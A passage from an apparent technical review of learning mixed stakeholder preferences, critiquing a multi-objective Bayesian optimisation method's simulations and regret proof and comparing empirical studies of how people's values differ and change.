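The rules so far assume that everyone gets the same option. If each group could have its own, economy residents would get P, environment residents would get Q, and the average utility would rise from −3.08 to −1.4. This also removes the need to compare people's utilities, since each group gets its favourite. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) take this approach, learning a separate way of acting for each group instead of one compromise.

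In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) address groups that overlap. A person can be young, a parent and a coffee expert, but gets only one recommendation. Their method keeps recommendations for each group, blends those of all the groups a person belongs to, and adjusts them after each answer. As the number of answers grows, every group gets the same guarantee against distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. If the members of a group share a favourite option, the group's distortion approaches 1.

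They tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person in the training data. They looked at six overlapping groups, including everyone together and groups defined by age, expertise and having children. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.12 with coffees chosen at random from the four, and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Nash learning had raised the average but left some groups worse off than a random choice would have.

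These groups were known in advance, but value profiles are hidden, so the city would need a few linked answers from each resident to know who should get which plan. Separate plans also work better for coffee than for transport, because if one district chooses the dirty plan, its neighbours breathe the polluted air too. The calculation above leaves this out by assuming that residents care only about their own plan.

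When the same people switch profiles, matching the plan to the situation also raises average utility from −3.08 to −1.4, provided the city always knows which profile is active. If the city judges correctly 80% of the time under either profile, the average is −2.24. At 60%, it is −3.08, the same as using P all the time. Even with perfect knowledge, matching is worthwhile only if running two plans lowers average utility by less than 1.68 points.

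## What the simulations and the regret bound show

Dubey and colleagues got all the answers in their experiments from simulated people. They had chosen these people's profiles themselves, so they could calculate how far each method fell short of the best choice. Their main measure is simple regret, the difference in utility between the best possible option and the best one tested so far. If the city's best possible plan has a mixture-expected utility of −2.72, and the best plan it has tested is P, with −3.08, the simple regret is 0.36.

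### The tasks and the simulated people

Two of the three tasks are standard mathematical test problems. DTLZ2 is smooth and fairly easy. WFG9 is harder because the effect of one design variable can depend on the others. The third task uses 10,000 simulated designs for the plastics plant mentioned earlier, which makes PET, the plastic used in most drinks bottles.

| Task | Objectives | Design variables | True shares of the profiles | Persistence $\rho$ | Response noise $\sigma$ |
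|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 6 | 7 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| WFG9 | 8 | 34 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| PET plant | 7 | 12 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Each profile puts 80% of its weight on one group of objectives and spreads the rest over the others. In DTLZ2, for example, one profile puts a weight of 0.4 on each of two objectives and 0.05 on each of the other four. In the plastics task, the three invented stakeholders care mainly about profit, the environment and health, respectively. For this task, the method loads Gaussian processes fitted in advance, so the task mainly tests how well the method learns priorities.

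These simulated people suit the method unusually well. They fall into sharply different types, their profiles never change, and they answer according to the kind of utility function and the probit model that the method fits. They also make few mistakes. With $\sigma=0.02$, a person picks the better of two outcomes 96% of the time when their utilities differ by only 0.05.

Dubey and colleagues run each method under two regimes. In the independent regime, every answer comes from a newly drawn profile. In the persistent regime, the person keeps the current profile with probability $\rho$ and otherwise draws again. As noted earlier, runs within one profile are longer than the paper's figure of five answers for $\rho=0.8$, averaging 8.3, 7.7 and 6.7 answers for the three stakeholders. The profile therefore changes about 6 times over 50 answers, while the paper's formula gives about 10.

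### The competing methods

The paper compares the full method with five others:

- The method of Ozaki and colleagues learns one set of weights and averages over its remaining uncertainty about them when it chooses a test.
- Astudillo and Frazier's method also learns one set of weights, but uses only the most probable one.
- A random-weights method asks people nothing. It draws new weights before each test and so explores the whole front.
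- A fixed-preference method receives the preferences at the start. Dubey and colleagues include it as an upper limit on performance.
- A variant of their own method uses weighted sums instead of the Chebyshev utility.

They also test the rules for choosing questions described earlier, including the one for a single profile.

### How much regret the method removes

The paper's headline figures are a regret of 0.282 for the new method and 0.697 for Ozaki and colleagues' method, a reduction of 60%. Dubey and colleagues introduce these figures with "for instance", after a general statement about all the benchmarks, and do not say which task they come from.

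The 60% reduction also depends on a rough estimate of the best possible utility, which Dubey and colleagues took from a random search of 500 designs. With 34 design variables, such a search can easily miss much better designs. If the true optimum were 0.5 higher than their estimate, the two regrets would be 0.782 and 1.197, and the reduction would be 35%. The gap between the methods would still be 0.415. We can't tell whether that gap is large in practice without knowing the task and which of the utility formulas discussed earlier the code used.

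The paper describes the results for each task in words and graphs:

- On DTLZ2, all methods improved quickly. The separating and blended rules came close to zero regret, and the single-profile rule and the fixed-preference method lagged slightly.
- On WFG9, the blended rule improved fastest and ended with the lowest regret. The single-profile rule and the random-weights method levelled off higher up.
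- On the plastics task, the gap between the blended rule and the methods with one utility function was the largest of the three.

The DTLZ2 result is odd, because a method that knows people's preferences from the start should not do worse than one that has to learn them. "Fixed preferences" may mean a single set of weights instead of the true mixture, in which case the method's performance is not an upper limit. The result could also be due to chance. The paper reports five runs per method in the results section but three in the implementation details. If two methods are equally good, the chance that every run of one beats every run of the other is 0.8% with five runs each, but 10% with three.

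The comparison with Ozaki and colleagues' method also changes several things at once. Their method fits the weights with a different algorithm and averages over uncertainty that Dubey's method ignores. In their experiments, it also received an improvement request with every comparison. Dubey's simulated people answer only comparisons, so Ozaki's method presumably had less information than it was designed for. A cleaner test would run Dubey's method with a cap of one profile and everything else unchanged.

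Still, mixed priorities probably explain much of the gap, because Ozaki and colleagues' method works well when its assumption of a single utility function holds. They tested it on simulated people who each had one fixed set of weights, in tasks with two to ten objectives and ten runs per task. It did about as well as a method that knew the weights, except in the task with ten objectives, where knowing them helped.

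### Whether it finds the right profiles

Dubey and colleagues also measure recovery error, because a method can have low regret without finding the true profiles. Since the inferred profiles are numbered arbitrarily, they first match each true profile to an inferred one so that the total error is as small as possible. They then add up the differences between the weights in each pair and average these sums over the pairs.

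Suppose the method infers profile 1 with weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) and profile 2 with weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Comparing profile 1 with the economy profile and profile 2 with the environment profile gives an error of 1.0 for each. Matching them the other way round reduces each error to 0.2. An uninformed guess of equal weights would have an error of 0.93 on DTLZ2.

On DTLZ2 with persistent profiles, the error under the separating rule fell sharply at first and then levelled off. The refining rule was slower and less stable, and the single-profile rule hardly improved. The blended rule had the lowest final error, which supports asking both kinds of question, at least when profiles persist. However, the error measure doesn't take the profiles' shares into account. If the model has five profiles and only three are real, a true profile can match one whose estimated share is almost zero.

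The estimated shares were less accurate. In the supplement, Dubey and colleagues describe the following results as close to the truth:

| Task | True shares | Approximate inferred shares |
|---|---|---|
| DTLZ2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| WFG9 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 |

In both tasks, the method overestimates the share of the most common profile by about 20 percentage points. On DTLZ2, it also estimates the smallest profile's share at half its true value. Errors of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose one option is 1 point better than another for the largest group and 1.5 points worse for the other two groups. On average, it is 0.25 points worse with the true DTLZ2 shares but 0.25 points better with the inferred shares.

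In the plastics task the estimates were closer, but the smallest profile's share was again too low. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning a minority's priorities from few answers. Persistence makes that harder. With $\rho=0.8$, there is a 28% chance that the smallest profile produces none of the first 20 answers. Even if it were known which profile produced each answer, the smallest profile's proportion of those 20 answers would have a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, compared with 10 in the independent regime. Dubey and colleagues report that the shares settled near their true values after about 20 rounds, with one comparison per round. Unless they had collected many comparisons before the first round, that accuracy was partly luck.

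### When the assumptions are wrong

Dubey and colleagues also varied the number of true profiles on WFG9. With two to six profiles, learning generally slowed as the number rose, but the final regret was low in every case. With only one, a method designed for a single utility function did best, but the mixture model remained competitive because it gave one profile most of the weight. So a city whose residents largely agree would do only slightly worse with the mixture model than with the single-utility method.

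The supplement reports tests with the wrong number of profiles and the wrong form of utility function. Allowing too many profiles seems fairly harmless in these simulations. On DTLZ2 and WFG9, the model could use five profiles when only three or four existed, and the extra ones ended with shares near zero. However, the simulated people gave no careless answers like those that created a false minority in the earlier example.

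The simulated people use the Chebyshev utility, so the weighted-sum variant among the competing methods has the wrong utility form by design. Fitting a Chebyshev model to people who use a weighted sum can be just as misleading. Suppose a resident judges plans by a weighted sum with equal weights, so P and Q tie and each beats R by 0.5. A Chebyshev model with weights (1/6, 1/6, 1/2, 1/6) fits this resident's answers perfectly, giving P and Q a utility of −2 and R a utility of −2.5. Those weights would imply that delay matters three times as much as any other objective, although the resident cares equally about all four.

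The error would show up only with a different kind of plan. With $\sigma=1$, the Chebyshev model predicts a 76% chance that the resident will prefer a plan with scores (6, 6, 1, 6) to P, but the true chance is 43%. A city can guard against this by fitting both utility forms and asking about outcomes for which the two forms give different predictions.

### The regret bound

Dubey and colleagues also offer a theorem about simple regret. With high probability, it states, the regret after $T$ tests satisfies

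$$R_T\le C_1\sqrt{\frac{\beta_T\gamma_T}{T}}+C_2\,\Delta_w+C_3\,\Delta_\eta+\varepsilon_T .$$

The four terms correspond to four sources of error:

- The first is error in the predicted scores. Here $\gamma_T$ is the most that $T$ tests can reveal about the objectives, and $\beta_T$ sets the width of the model's confidence bands.
- $\Delta_w$ is the error in the profiles' weights.
- $\Delta_\eta$ is the error in their shares.
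- $\varepsilon_T$ is the error from failing to find the highest value of the acquisition function.

The researchers present this as a breakdown of the final regret, not a guarantee that it will shrink at a known rate. They add that if the last three terms go to zero, the first term determines how fast regret falls.

The proof begins with a sound argument about a single round. Let $x^*$ be the best option, $x_t$ the option tested in round $t$, and $\bar U$ the true mixture-expected utility. The method ranks options by predicted utility, so it can prefer $x_t$ to $x^*$ only if it overrates $x_t$, underrates $x^*$, or tests an option that it does not rank first. Adding up these possibilities gives

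$$\bar U(x^*)-\bar U(x_t)\le\frac{g_t(x^*)+g_t(x_t)}{c}+\frac{2B}{c^2}\Delta_{w,t}+\frac{2B}{c}\Delta_{\eta,t}+\varepsilon_t ,$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the largest error in the predicted scores of option $x$, $c$ is the smallest weight in any profile, and $B$ is the largest possible score. In this inequality, $\varepsilon_t$ is the amount by which the predicted utility of the tested option falls below the highest predicted utility. The theorem does not follow from it.

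#### The error at the best option

The inequality includes the prediction error at the best option, $g_t(x^*)$, but the theorem in the appendix includes only the error at tested options. This matters because testing an option reduces uncertainty mainly about that option and similar ones. In the earlier emissions example, measuring plan P exactly reduced the standard deviation for a very different plan only from 2 to 1.99. If that different plan is the best one, the city can keep testing plans similar to P and learn almost nothing about it.

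A small example shows that the appendix's theorem is false as stated. Suppose the city knows the profiles exactly, tests are exact, and there are two plans with unrelated scores. Plan A has a true utility of −4 and plan B of −3, but the model initially predicts −5 for both. If the city always tests the plan with the highest predicted utility, it might start with A. The result is −4, which is higher than the −5 predicted for B, so the city keeps testing A and never tries B. From the second round on, every term in the theorem is zero, but the regret remains 1.

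Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty for a single objective in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*. Their bound for each round also contains the uncertainty at the best point, and they note that the sum of this uncertainty over rounds is "problem-dependent and unknown". They remove the uncertainty term by comparing the expected improvement of the tested point with that of the best point. This adds another term, for how much the tested point's predicted value exceeds the best so far, and they need further proofs to show that this term stays small enough.

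As a result, the regret bound shrinks more slowly. For the kind of Gaussian process that Dubey and colleagues use, Wang and colleagues prove that average regret falls roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithms, while the first term of Dubey's theorem falls as $T^{-1/2}$. Halving Wang's bound therefore takes about 16 times as many tests, compared with four times as many for the first term of Dubey's.

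Their guarantee also depends on defining the best result so far as the model's own estimate. If the method uses the best raw test result instead, as in Dubey's rule, they prove only that either cumulative regret grows slowly enough or the gap between the best noisy result and the true optimum shrinks quickly. A lucky error in one noisy test can set a standard that no option meets, and the search may then explore too much. This problem does not arise when tests are exact.

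A different rule for choosing tests would avoid the missing term. Suppose the city tests the plan with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the top of the range in which a plan's utility probably lies. That estimate is at least as high as the best plan's optimistic estimate, which is at least as high as the best plan's true utility. The regret in that round is then no larger than the width of the tested plan's range. With profiles inferred from answers, the range would also have to allow for errors in the weights and shares.

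#### Minima from different rounds

Simple regret depends on the best round so far, which justifies taking the smallest value of the whole right-hand side over all rounds. The proof instead takes the smallest value of each term separately, and these can come from different rounds. If two error terms are 0 and 1 in the first round and 1 and 0 in the second, their separate minima add up to 0, but their sum is 1 in both rounds. This could happen if the city predicts scores well while the profiles are still wrong, and later has good profiles but tests a plan whose scores it predicts badly.

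This part is easy to repair by using averages. The smallest total is never larger than the average total, which is the sum of the average errors. In the example, that gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The version in the main text is different again, combining the profile errors from the last round with a score term from the best round.

#### Expected improvement and predicted utility

In the proof, $\varepsilon_T$ is the shortfall in predicted utility, although the main text describes it as a numerical error, which a better search for the highest acquisition value could remove. Expected improvement often produces such a shortfall by design. In the earlier example, option A had a predicted utility of 6.1, and option B had 5.5 with much more uncertainty. Expected improvement selects B, so the shortfall is 0.6 even if the computer finds the highest acquisition value exactly.

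If the shortfall is always zero, the method never explores and can get stuck, as with plans A and B above. If the method explores, the last term of the bound may not go to zero. So the proof does not show that the algorithm's regret falls at the stated rate, even when the profiles are known.

#### Convergence of the profiles

Finally, the theorem assumes, without proof, that the inferred weights and shares approach the true ones, and whether they do is what a user would most like to know. No known theorem guarantees that anonymous comparisons determine three or more profiles under the Chebyshev utility, and the simulations ended with sizeable errors in the shares. The proof also cites a "Lemma X", evidently a placeholder, for a standard step that is easy to fill in.

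### The bound that survives

The single-round inequality still holds if the true scores lie within the model's confidence bands and the predicted scores stay within the same limits as the true ones. It shows which errors matter most. The table gives the largest possible effect of one unit of each error when scores run from 0 to 1 and the smallest weight is 0.05, as in DTLZ2. The last column uses the usual Chebyshev formula, which multiplies by the weights instead of dividing by them.

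| Source of error | Multiplier in the proof | Multiplier with the usual formula |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores of the best option | 20 | 1 |
| Predicted scores of the tested option | 20 | 1 |
| Profile weights | 800 | 2 |
| Profile shares | 40 | 2 |
| Shortfall in predicted utility | 1 | 1 |

With the proof's formula, an error of 0.1 in the weights can add 80 to the bound. Two utilities can differ by at most 20, so the bound then gives no information. With the usual formula, the same error adds at most 0.2, so correcting the formula would also make the theory far more useful.

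The city can't calculate this bound, because it doesn't know the true profiles or the best plan. But it can calculate the largest remaining uncertainty among all the plans, and the best plan's uncertainty can't be larger than that. This is why some tests in unexplored areas are worth running, even if nothing there looks promising yet.

### Fewer groups than value systems

The simulations by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) are a useful comparison because they separately measure how well a method predicts people's answers, how many groups it finds and how good the resulting decisions are. Their computer agents learn how to act over many steps, and each answer is labelled with the identity of the simulated person who gave it.

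In the first task, firefighters deal with a burning building and weigh professional conduct against saving lives no matter what. The society has five value systems, each held by three people. In the second task, a driver weighs reaching the destination against safety and comfort. This society has 14 value systems, each held by two people. The researchers ran every method ten times on the same data.

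They compared their method with two others. The first learns to act well for any weights but does not look for groups, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each person to the set that fitted best. The second is their own earlier method, which learns groups from a fixed collection of comparisons, without asking people about the behaviour it is learning. Representativeness is again the average proportion of choices predicted correctly. Utility loss is the gap between the learned behaviour and the best available, measured at the weights where that gap is largest.

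| Method | Firefighters: representativeness | Firefighters: utility loss | Car: representativeness | Car: utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, with new questions during learning | 0.968 | 0.17 | 0.908 | 1.52 |
| Evenly spaced weights | 0.922 | 1.24 | 0.890 | 1.78 |
| Groups, with a fixed set of comparisons | 0.915 | 46.7 | 0.771 | 18.6 |

The new method has a clear advantage in the firefighter task. In the car task, its lead in representativeness is small but larger than would be expected from variation between runs, while the difference in utility loss is well within that variation.

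The firefighter results also show that a method can predict choices well and still lead to poor decisions. Two methods predicted almost the same proportion of choices correctly, 0.922 and 0.915, but one had a utility loss of 1.24 and the other of 46.7. The method with the larger loss had learned to score the examples in its data, but its scores were wrong for the new behaviour it led to. Asking new questions during the search, as Dubey's method also does, helps to prevent this.

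A method can also predict choices well without finding the true number of value systems. In the firefighter task, the new method found four groups in eight of the ten runs and five in the other two, and two groups with different weights sometimes led to exactly the same behaviour. In the car task, it found only four to six groups, although there were 14 value systems and it could use up to 15 groups. It still predicted about 91% of choices, because many of the 14 value systems lead to nearly the same answers. Even among the few groups it found, the two most similar disagreed on only about 4% of comparisons.

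Merging such similar groups may do little harm when the goal is to choose an option. But a council would be wrong to read "five groups" as a description of its residents, even though the model predicts their answers well and uses data on who gave each one. Dubey's method has to find its profiles without that data.

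## Checking the profiles against real people

Dubey's simulated people fell into a few distinct types because the researchers built them that way. A city's residents might instead share one set of priorities, differ by degrees without forming types, or change their minds from one month to the next. The method could still return a handful of profiles in any of these cases. The studies of real people below give some idea of what to expect, though none tested Dubey's method.

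### Three groups of train travellers

The Swiss survey comes closest to the city's problem, because its 388 travellers had to trade off time, cost and comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted three groups and report these averages over ten runs:

| Group | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
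| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |
| All three groups together | 388 | | | | 84.5% |
| One group for everybody | 388 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 80.7% |

The two extra groups add 3.8 percentage points, or about one more correct choice for every three travellers.

Part of that gain is probably luck. The paper describes no separate set of answers for testing, so the percentages appear to measure fit to the same answers that formed the groups. Suppose every traveller had the comfort profile and followed it on a random 80.7% of choices. A second profile that disagreed with it on 43% of choices (the figure for the two most similar of the three groups) would still fit a few people better by chance. Giving each person whichever profile better fitted their nine answers would raise agreement by 0.8 points, the same gain the researchers got by going from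 one group to two. Two such extra profiles would add about 1.5 points. Chance selection therefore explains less than half of the gain from three groups, though adjusting the weights to the same answers would inflate the fit further.

Better evidence for the groups comes from facts the algorithm never used. Business travellers make up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the whole sample. That is about 20 people, when a random division would give about 8, and the difference is far too large to be chance. People on shopping trips make up 16% of the cost group and 8% of the sample, but that is only 6 people instead of 3. So the time group probably reflects something real, but that may be the type of trip rather than the type of person. Someone who pays for speed on a business trip may look for the cheapest train on holiday.

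The groups were fairly stable when the researchers restarted the algorithm. The sizes of the two larger groups typically varied by 13 or 14 people, and the time group's weight on time varied by 0.16. When the researchers loosened the requirement that each value keep its agreed meaning, the groups were much less stable. The time group vanished, and the largest group, with 166 people, split its weight almost equally between cost and comfort. A single group reproduced more choices (89.5%) than three groups did (86.4%). This can happen because the algorithm optimizes for distinct groups as well as accuracy, and because the researchers trained the single group for longer.

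The researchers also dropped the three values and fitted one neural-network utility to all the travellers, which reproduced 96.4% of the choices. They conclude that travellers' utilities are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. But the network could have fitted many quirks of individual answers, because a network of the size they describe has about 2,700 adjustable numbers, the survey has only 3,492 answers, and no two travellers judged the same pair of routes. A test on answers kept out of the fitting would show whether a more flexible utility explains far more of the choices than extra groups do.

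### Films and robot videos

Zuccato and colleagues did hold out answers. They took 50 popular films whose ratings varied especially widely and converted 206 people's ratings of them into comparisons. Their mixture model, in which each person belongs to one group, found two groups, with 124 and 82 people. The model did not use age or gender, but the larger group was older on average (32 against 26) and had a higher share of women (30% against 12%).

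The model gave two groups a posterior probability of about 98%, but the number of groups is less certain than that figure suggests. The researchers had set the concentration parameter to 0.007, which makes the expected number of groups 1.04 before seeing any data. Because this prior strongly favors fewer groups, it makes the second group more credible, but the absence of a third is only weak evidence that none exists. When the researchers instead fitted mixtures with a fixed number of groups, two, six and eight all seemed reasonable. A standard procedure for dividing people into definite groups also failed to find a meaningful division, so the researchers used two others, whose assignments differed for 8 of the 206 people.

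The researchers tested prediction by removing one comparison per person and calculating the probability each model gave to the person's actual choice. The mean was 0.68 for both the two-group mixture and the model that infers the number of groups, and the medians were 0.70 and 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, so both models clearly learned something. But the researchers report no figure for a single group, so we can't tell how much dividing people into groups helped. The models also estimate a separate ranking for each person, which could account for much of their success.

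Myers and colleagues tested two profiles against one utility function in the user studies described earlier. For the test, each person in the moon-lander study ranked ten extra lists of six videos. In the robot study, each pair of people shared ten lists, and the researchers randomly chose which of the two would rank each list. The score is the average log probability the model assigned to the actual rankings. Scores closer to zero are better.

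| Study | One utility | Two profiles | Guessing among the 720 rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander, 24 people | −8.23 | −5.91 | −6.58 |
| Robot with a banana, 13 pairs of people | −5.21 | −4.70 | −6.58 |

Two profiles did clearly better than a single utility in the moon-lander study, but in the robot study the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The comparison also favors the mixture, because the single utility came from a crude rule that added up the features of each top-ranked video and ignored the other five places in the ranking. This is why the single utility did worse than guessing. The same ranking model with one profile would have been a fairer baseline.

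The studies show that a mixture can separate two sources of disagreement in real rankings that are not labeled by source. Neither study tests whether people fall into types. In the moon-lander study, the two profiles were instructions from the researchers. In the robot study, people followed their own preferences, but each data set came from only two people, so each profile corresponded to one person.

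### What one flexible utility can explain

In *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked one chemist to compare 2,200 pairs of molecules that might become drugs, which took about 10 hours. No one else took part, although the paper often refers to experts. For one of the two target proteins, the utility depended on how strongly a molecule binds to the protein, how readily it dissolves in fat, its weight, and how long it lasts in the body.

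The researchers fitted models to 80% of 1,200 comparisons and tested them on the rest. A single Gaussian-process utility predicted 80.4% of the held-out answers. A linear utility, which gives each property a fixed weight, predicted only 61%. Adding terms for combinations of up to four properties raised this to 74%.

Data from one chemist can't show how people differ, but the result is a reason for caution when looking for differences with a simple utility function. Suppose a chemist wants molecules of medium weight. The chemist will pick the heavier of two light molecules and the lighter of two heavy ones. A model that gives each objective a fixed weight would need two opposite profiles to explain these choices, although the chemist has one stable preference.

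Dang and colleagues also checked the decisions against evidence other than the chemist's answers. Their method screened 6% of a library of 100,000 molecules and found 16 of the 37 known drugs for the protein. Choosing by binding strength alone found about 8. The city has no list of plans known to be good, but it might be able to compare its recommendation with satisfaction surveys from places that carried out similar plans.

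A larger study can separate disagreement between experts from inconsistency within each expert. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023), Choung, Vianello and colleagues collected over 5,000 comparisons of molecules from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In two preliminary rounds, agreement between chemists was 0.40 and 0.32, while chemists' agreement with their own earlier answers was 0.60 and 0.59. The two comparisons use different versions of kappa, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that the chemists had some lasting differences of opinion as well as a good deal of individual inconsistency. A model that allowed for only one of these would miss part of the variation in their answers.

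### Types or degrees in moral judgement

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid a crash. Its creators grouped countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters according to their average answers. Countries' averages can differ even when their people's values mostly overlap, so these clusters aren't necessarily three moral profiles. Suppose the weight that people put on sparing the young averages 0.5 in one country and 0.6 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. A random person from the second country then has a higher weight than a random person from the first only 64% of the time. Clustering algorithms can also divide countries into groups even when the differences between them are gradual.

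*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) analyses Moral Machine answers without assuming types within a country. Each person $i$ in group $g$ has their own weights, drawn from a normal distribution around the group's average:

$$w_i\sim\mathcal{N}(w^g,\Sigma^g).$$

Here $w^g$ is the average set of weights, and $\Sigma^g$ describes how much people vary and which weights tend to rise and fall together. The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates the group and its members at the same time. If someone has answered only a few questions, their estimated weights stay close to the group's average, and further answers can move them away from it. The paper illustrates the variation with three Danish respondents who belong to the same group but have different inferred principles.

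The model assumes gradual variation, so fitting it doesn't prove that there are no types. But it weakens the argument that types are needed to keep the number of unknowns small. For the city's four objectives, three numbers describe the average weights, since the fourth follows from the others, and six describe the variation around them. That makes nine numbers for the whole population, compared with seven for two profiles and eleven for three. (Weights that must be non-negative and sum to one need a transformation before a normal distribution can describe them, but this doesn't change the count.)

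A model that assumes everyone has the same values can still improve greatly if it includes the right considerations. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compared a simple model of Moral Machine choices with a neural network and used the cases where their predictions differed to find considerations the simple model lacked. The researchers added six, such as humans versus animals, young versus old, and high versus low social status. The simple model then predicted 77.1% of choices correctly, almost as many as the network. If the city's model predicts poorly, the cause could therefore just as well be a missing objective as a missing group of residents.

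### Whether people give the same answer later

Dubey's model draws a new profile for every answer. The kidney studies mentioned earlier can test this because they repeated questions. In the larger study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 82 people chose between the same pairs of patients twice in each of up to ten sessions. On one question, the combined answers split 53–47. If everyone drew a new profile from the same shares each time, each person's own answers would tend to split that way too. People would then give their own more frequent answer about 60% of the time, because a small number of answers rarely splits exactly evenly by chance. They actually gave it 86% of the time.

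Lasting disagreement ($\tau$) is about 0.6 for this question, and it would be zero if people drew a new profile for every answer. So most of the disagreement was between people, and a model with one label per person would describe it far better than Dubey's model. This suggests that people's differences last, but people could fall into distinct types or vary along a continuum.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain the remaining inconsistency. On three easy questions, where almost everybody agreed, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time. When asked to confirm each choice, they went back and changed it in fewer than 2% of cases. People apparently meant their answers, even when they had answered differently a few days before.

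In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between two patients who differed in up to eight ways, and six of the choices appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other.

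The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and measured how well the models for two sessions agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients:

$$\text{model stability}=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the proportion of pairs on which the two models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the proportion expected by chance. If the models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the stability is 0.6. Random errors that are equally common in every session would reduce this figure by the same amount whether the sessions were one day or ten days apart. But stability fell as the gap grew, which suggests that some people's way of deciding really changed.

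Some people changed by considering fewer features in later sessions, while others seemed to change at random. Prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable, and these errors grew over time. Instability may be higher among the public, because only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks returned for at least three sessions. The study also lasted no more than two weeks, while a transport plan may last for decades.

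### Testing the profiles in a new survey

These studies suggest that residents will differ in real and fairly lasting ways, that their answers will include a good deal of inconsistency, and that they may not fall into distinct types. The city can learn more from its own survey. Suppose 200 residents each answer 15 questions, and the analysts store each answer with its date and a random code for the person.

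Simulated residents can't replace this survey, even if a language model plays them. *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) tested a recommender for rented homes on personas such as a student who wants low rent near the city centre. With the same starting assumptions, the recommender ordered 60.5% of pairs correctly when a language model played the personas and 55.6% when a formula did. Eichelbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may not reflect real decisions and leave tests with people to future work. A city that tested its method on four personas would also learn nothing about its residents' types, because it would have chosen the four types itself.

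#### Predict answers that the model has not seen

Before fitting anything, the analysts should set aside three answers from each resident. They then fit four kinds of model to the remaining answers:

- one profile for everybody
- one flexible utility function for everybody, such as a Gaussian process
- several profiles, with each resident belonging to one
- separate weights for each resident, varying gradually around a common average

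Each model predicts a resident's three held-out answers, and the last two models can use that resident's other twelve answers. A prediction's score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual answer. A model that always predicts 50% scores −0.69. If the city consists of economy and environment residents, the best single prediction for P versus R is a 60% chance of P, which scores −0.67 on average. A model given each resident's profile scores −0.32.

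This score also penalises overconfidence, which the percentage of correct predictions does not. For example, the resident halfway between the two profiles prefers P to R 56% of the time. A model that places this resident firmly in the economy profile predicts 92% and scores −1.17 on average. A model with gradual variation would get the same number of answers right, but it could predict 56% and score −0.69.

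To compare two models, the analysts should first average the difference in scores for each resident, then judge the uncertainty from how much these averages vary between residents. Treating the 600 held-out answers as independent would exaggerate the precision. The analysts should also estimate the profiles without some of the residents, then place each of those residents using only a few of their answers. This tests whether profiles found in one set of residents also describe others.

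| Result on held-out answers | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| All models score about −0.69 | The questions are confusing, or people are guessing | Rewrite the questions and try them on a few people before collecting more answers |
| One profile does as well as the others | Residents largely agree, or each has answered too few questions | Use one profile for now, and ask some residents many more questions |
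| The flexible utility does best | The importance of an objective depends on its score | Change the utility formula, then test for profiles again |
| Gradual variation does best | Residents differ by degrees | Use individual weights for the decision, and profiles only as a summary |
| Several profiles do best | Residents may fall into types | Keep the profiles and continue with the other checks |

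A missing objective can make all four models predict poorly. If the scores are poor even though people answer repeated questions consistently, the analysts should look at the worst predictions and ask the residents involved what they considered when choosing. They may discover another difference between the plans, such as noise or the number of trees.

#### Refit the model many times

Fitting can fail because the algorithm stopped at a poor solution or because the answers contain too little information. To tell which, the analysts can fit the same answers from 20 random starting points. If the fits disagree but one clearly explains the answers better, they should keep that one and use more starting points in future. If very different profiles explain the answers equally well, more computing won't help, and the city needs to collect rankings or ask better-chosen questions.

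The analysts can check whether they have enough data by splitting the residents into random halves, fitting profiles to each half separately, and classifying all 200 residents with both sets of profiles. They should split by resident, because splitting by answer would put the same people in both halves. After matching the profiles between the two sets, they count how many residents change groups. If many do, they can merge similar profiles or model values as varying gradually. A profile with a 5% share has only 10 members among 200 residents, or about 5 in each half, so it may disappear from one half even if it is real. The analysts should recruit more people like those 10 before deciding whether to keep the profile.

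The analysts should also record the recommended plan for each fit. If it is always P, the city can build P without settling how many profiles there are. If it varies, the council should know before it votes.

#### Ask some questions again

Each resident should answer two or three questions twice in the first session and again several weeks later. The kidney studies changed which patient appeared on the left and the order of the features, so that people were less likely to recognise a repeated question. They also included easy questions, which help to identify people who are not paying attention. For P versus R, with the shares and noise used throughout, the chance of two different answers depends on how long priorities last:

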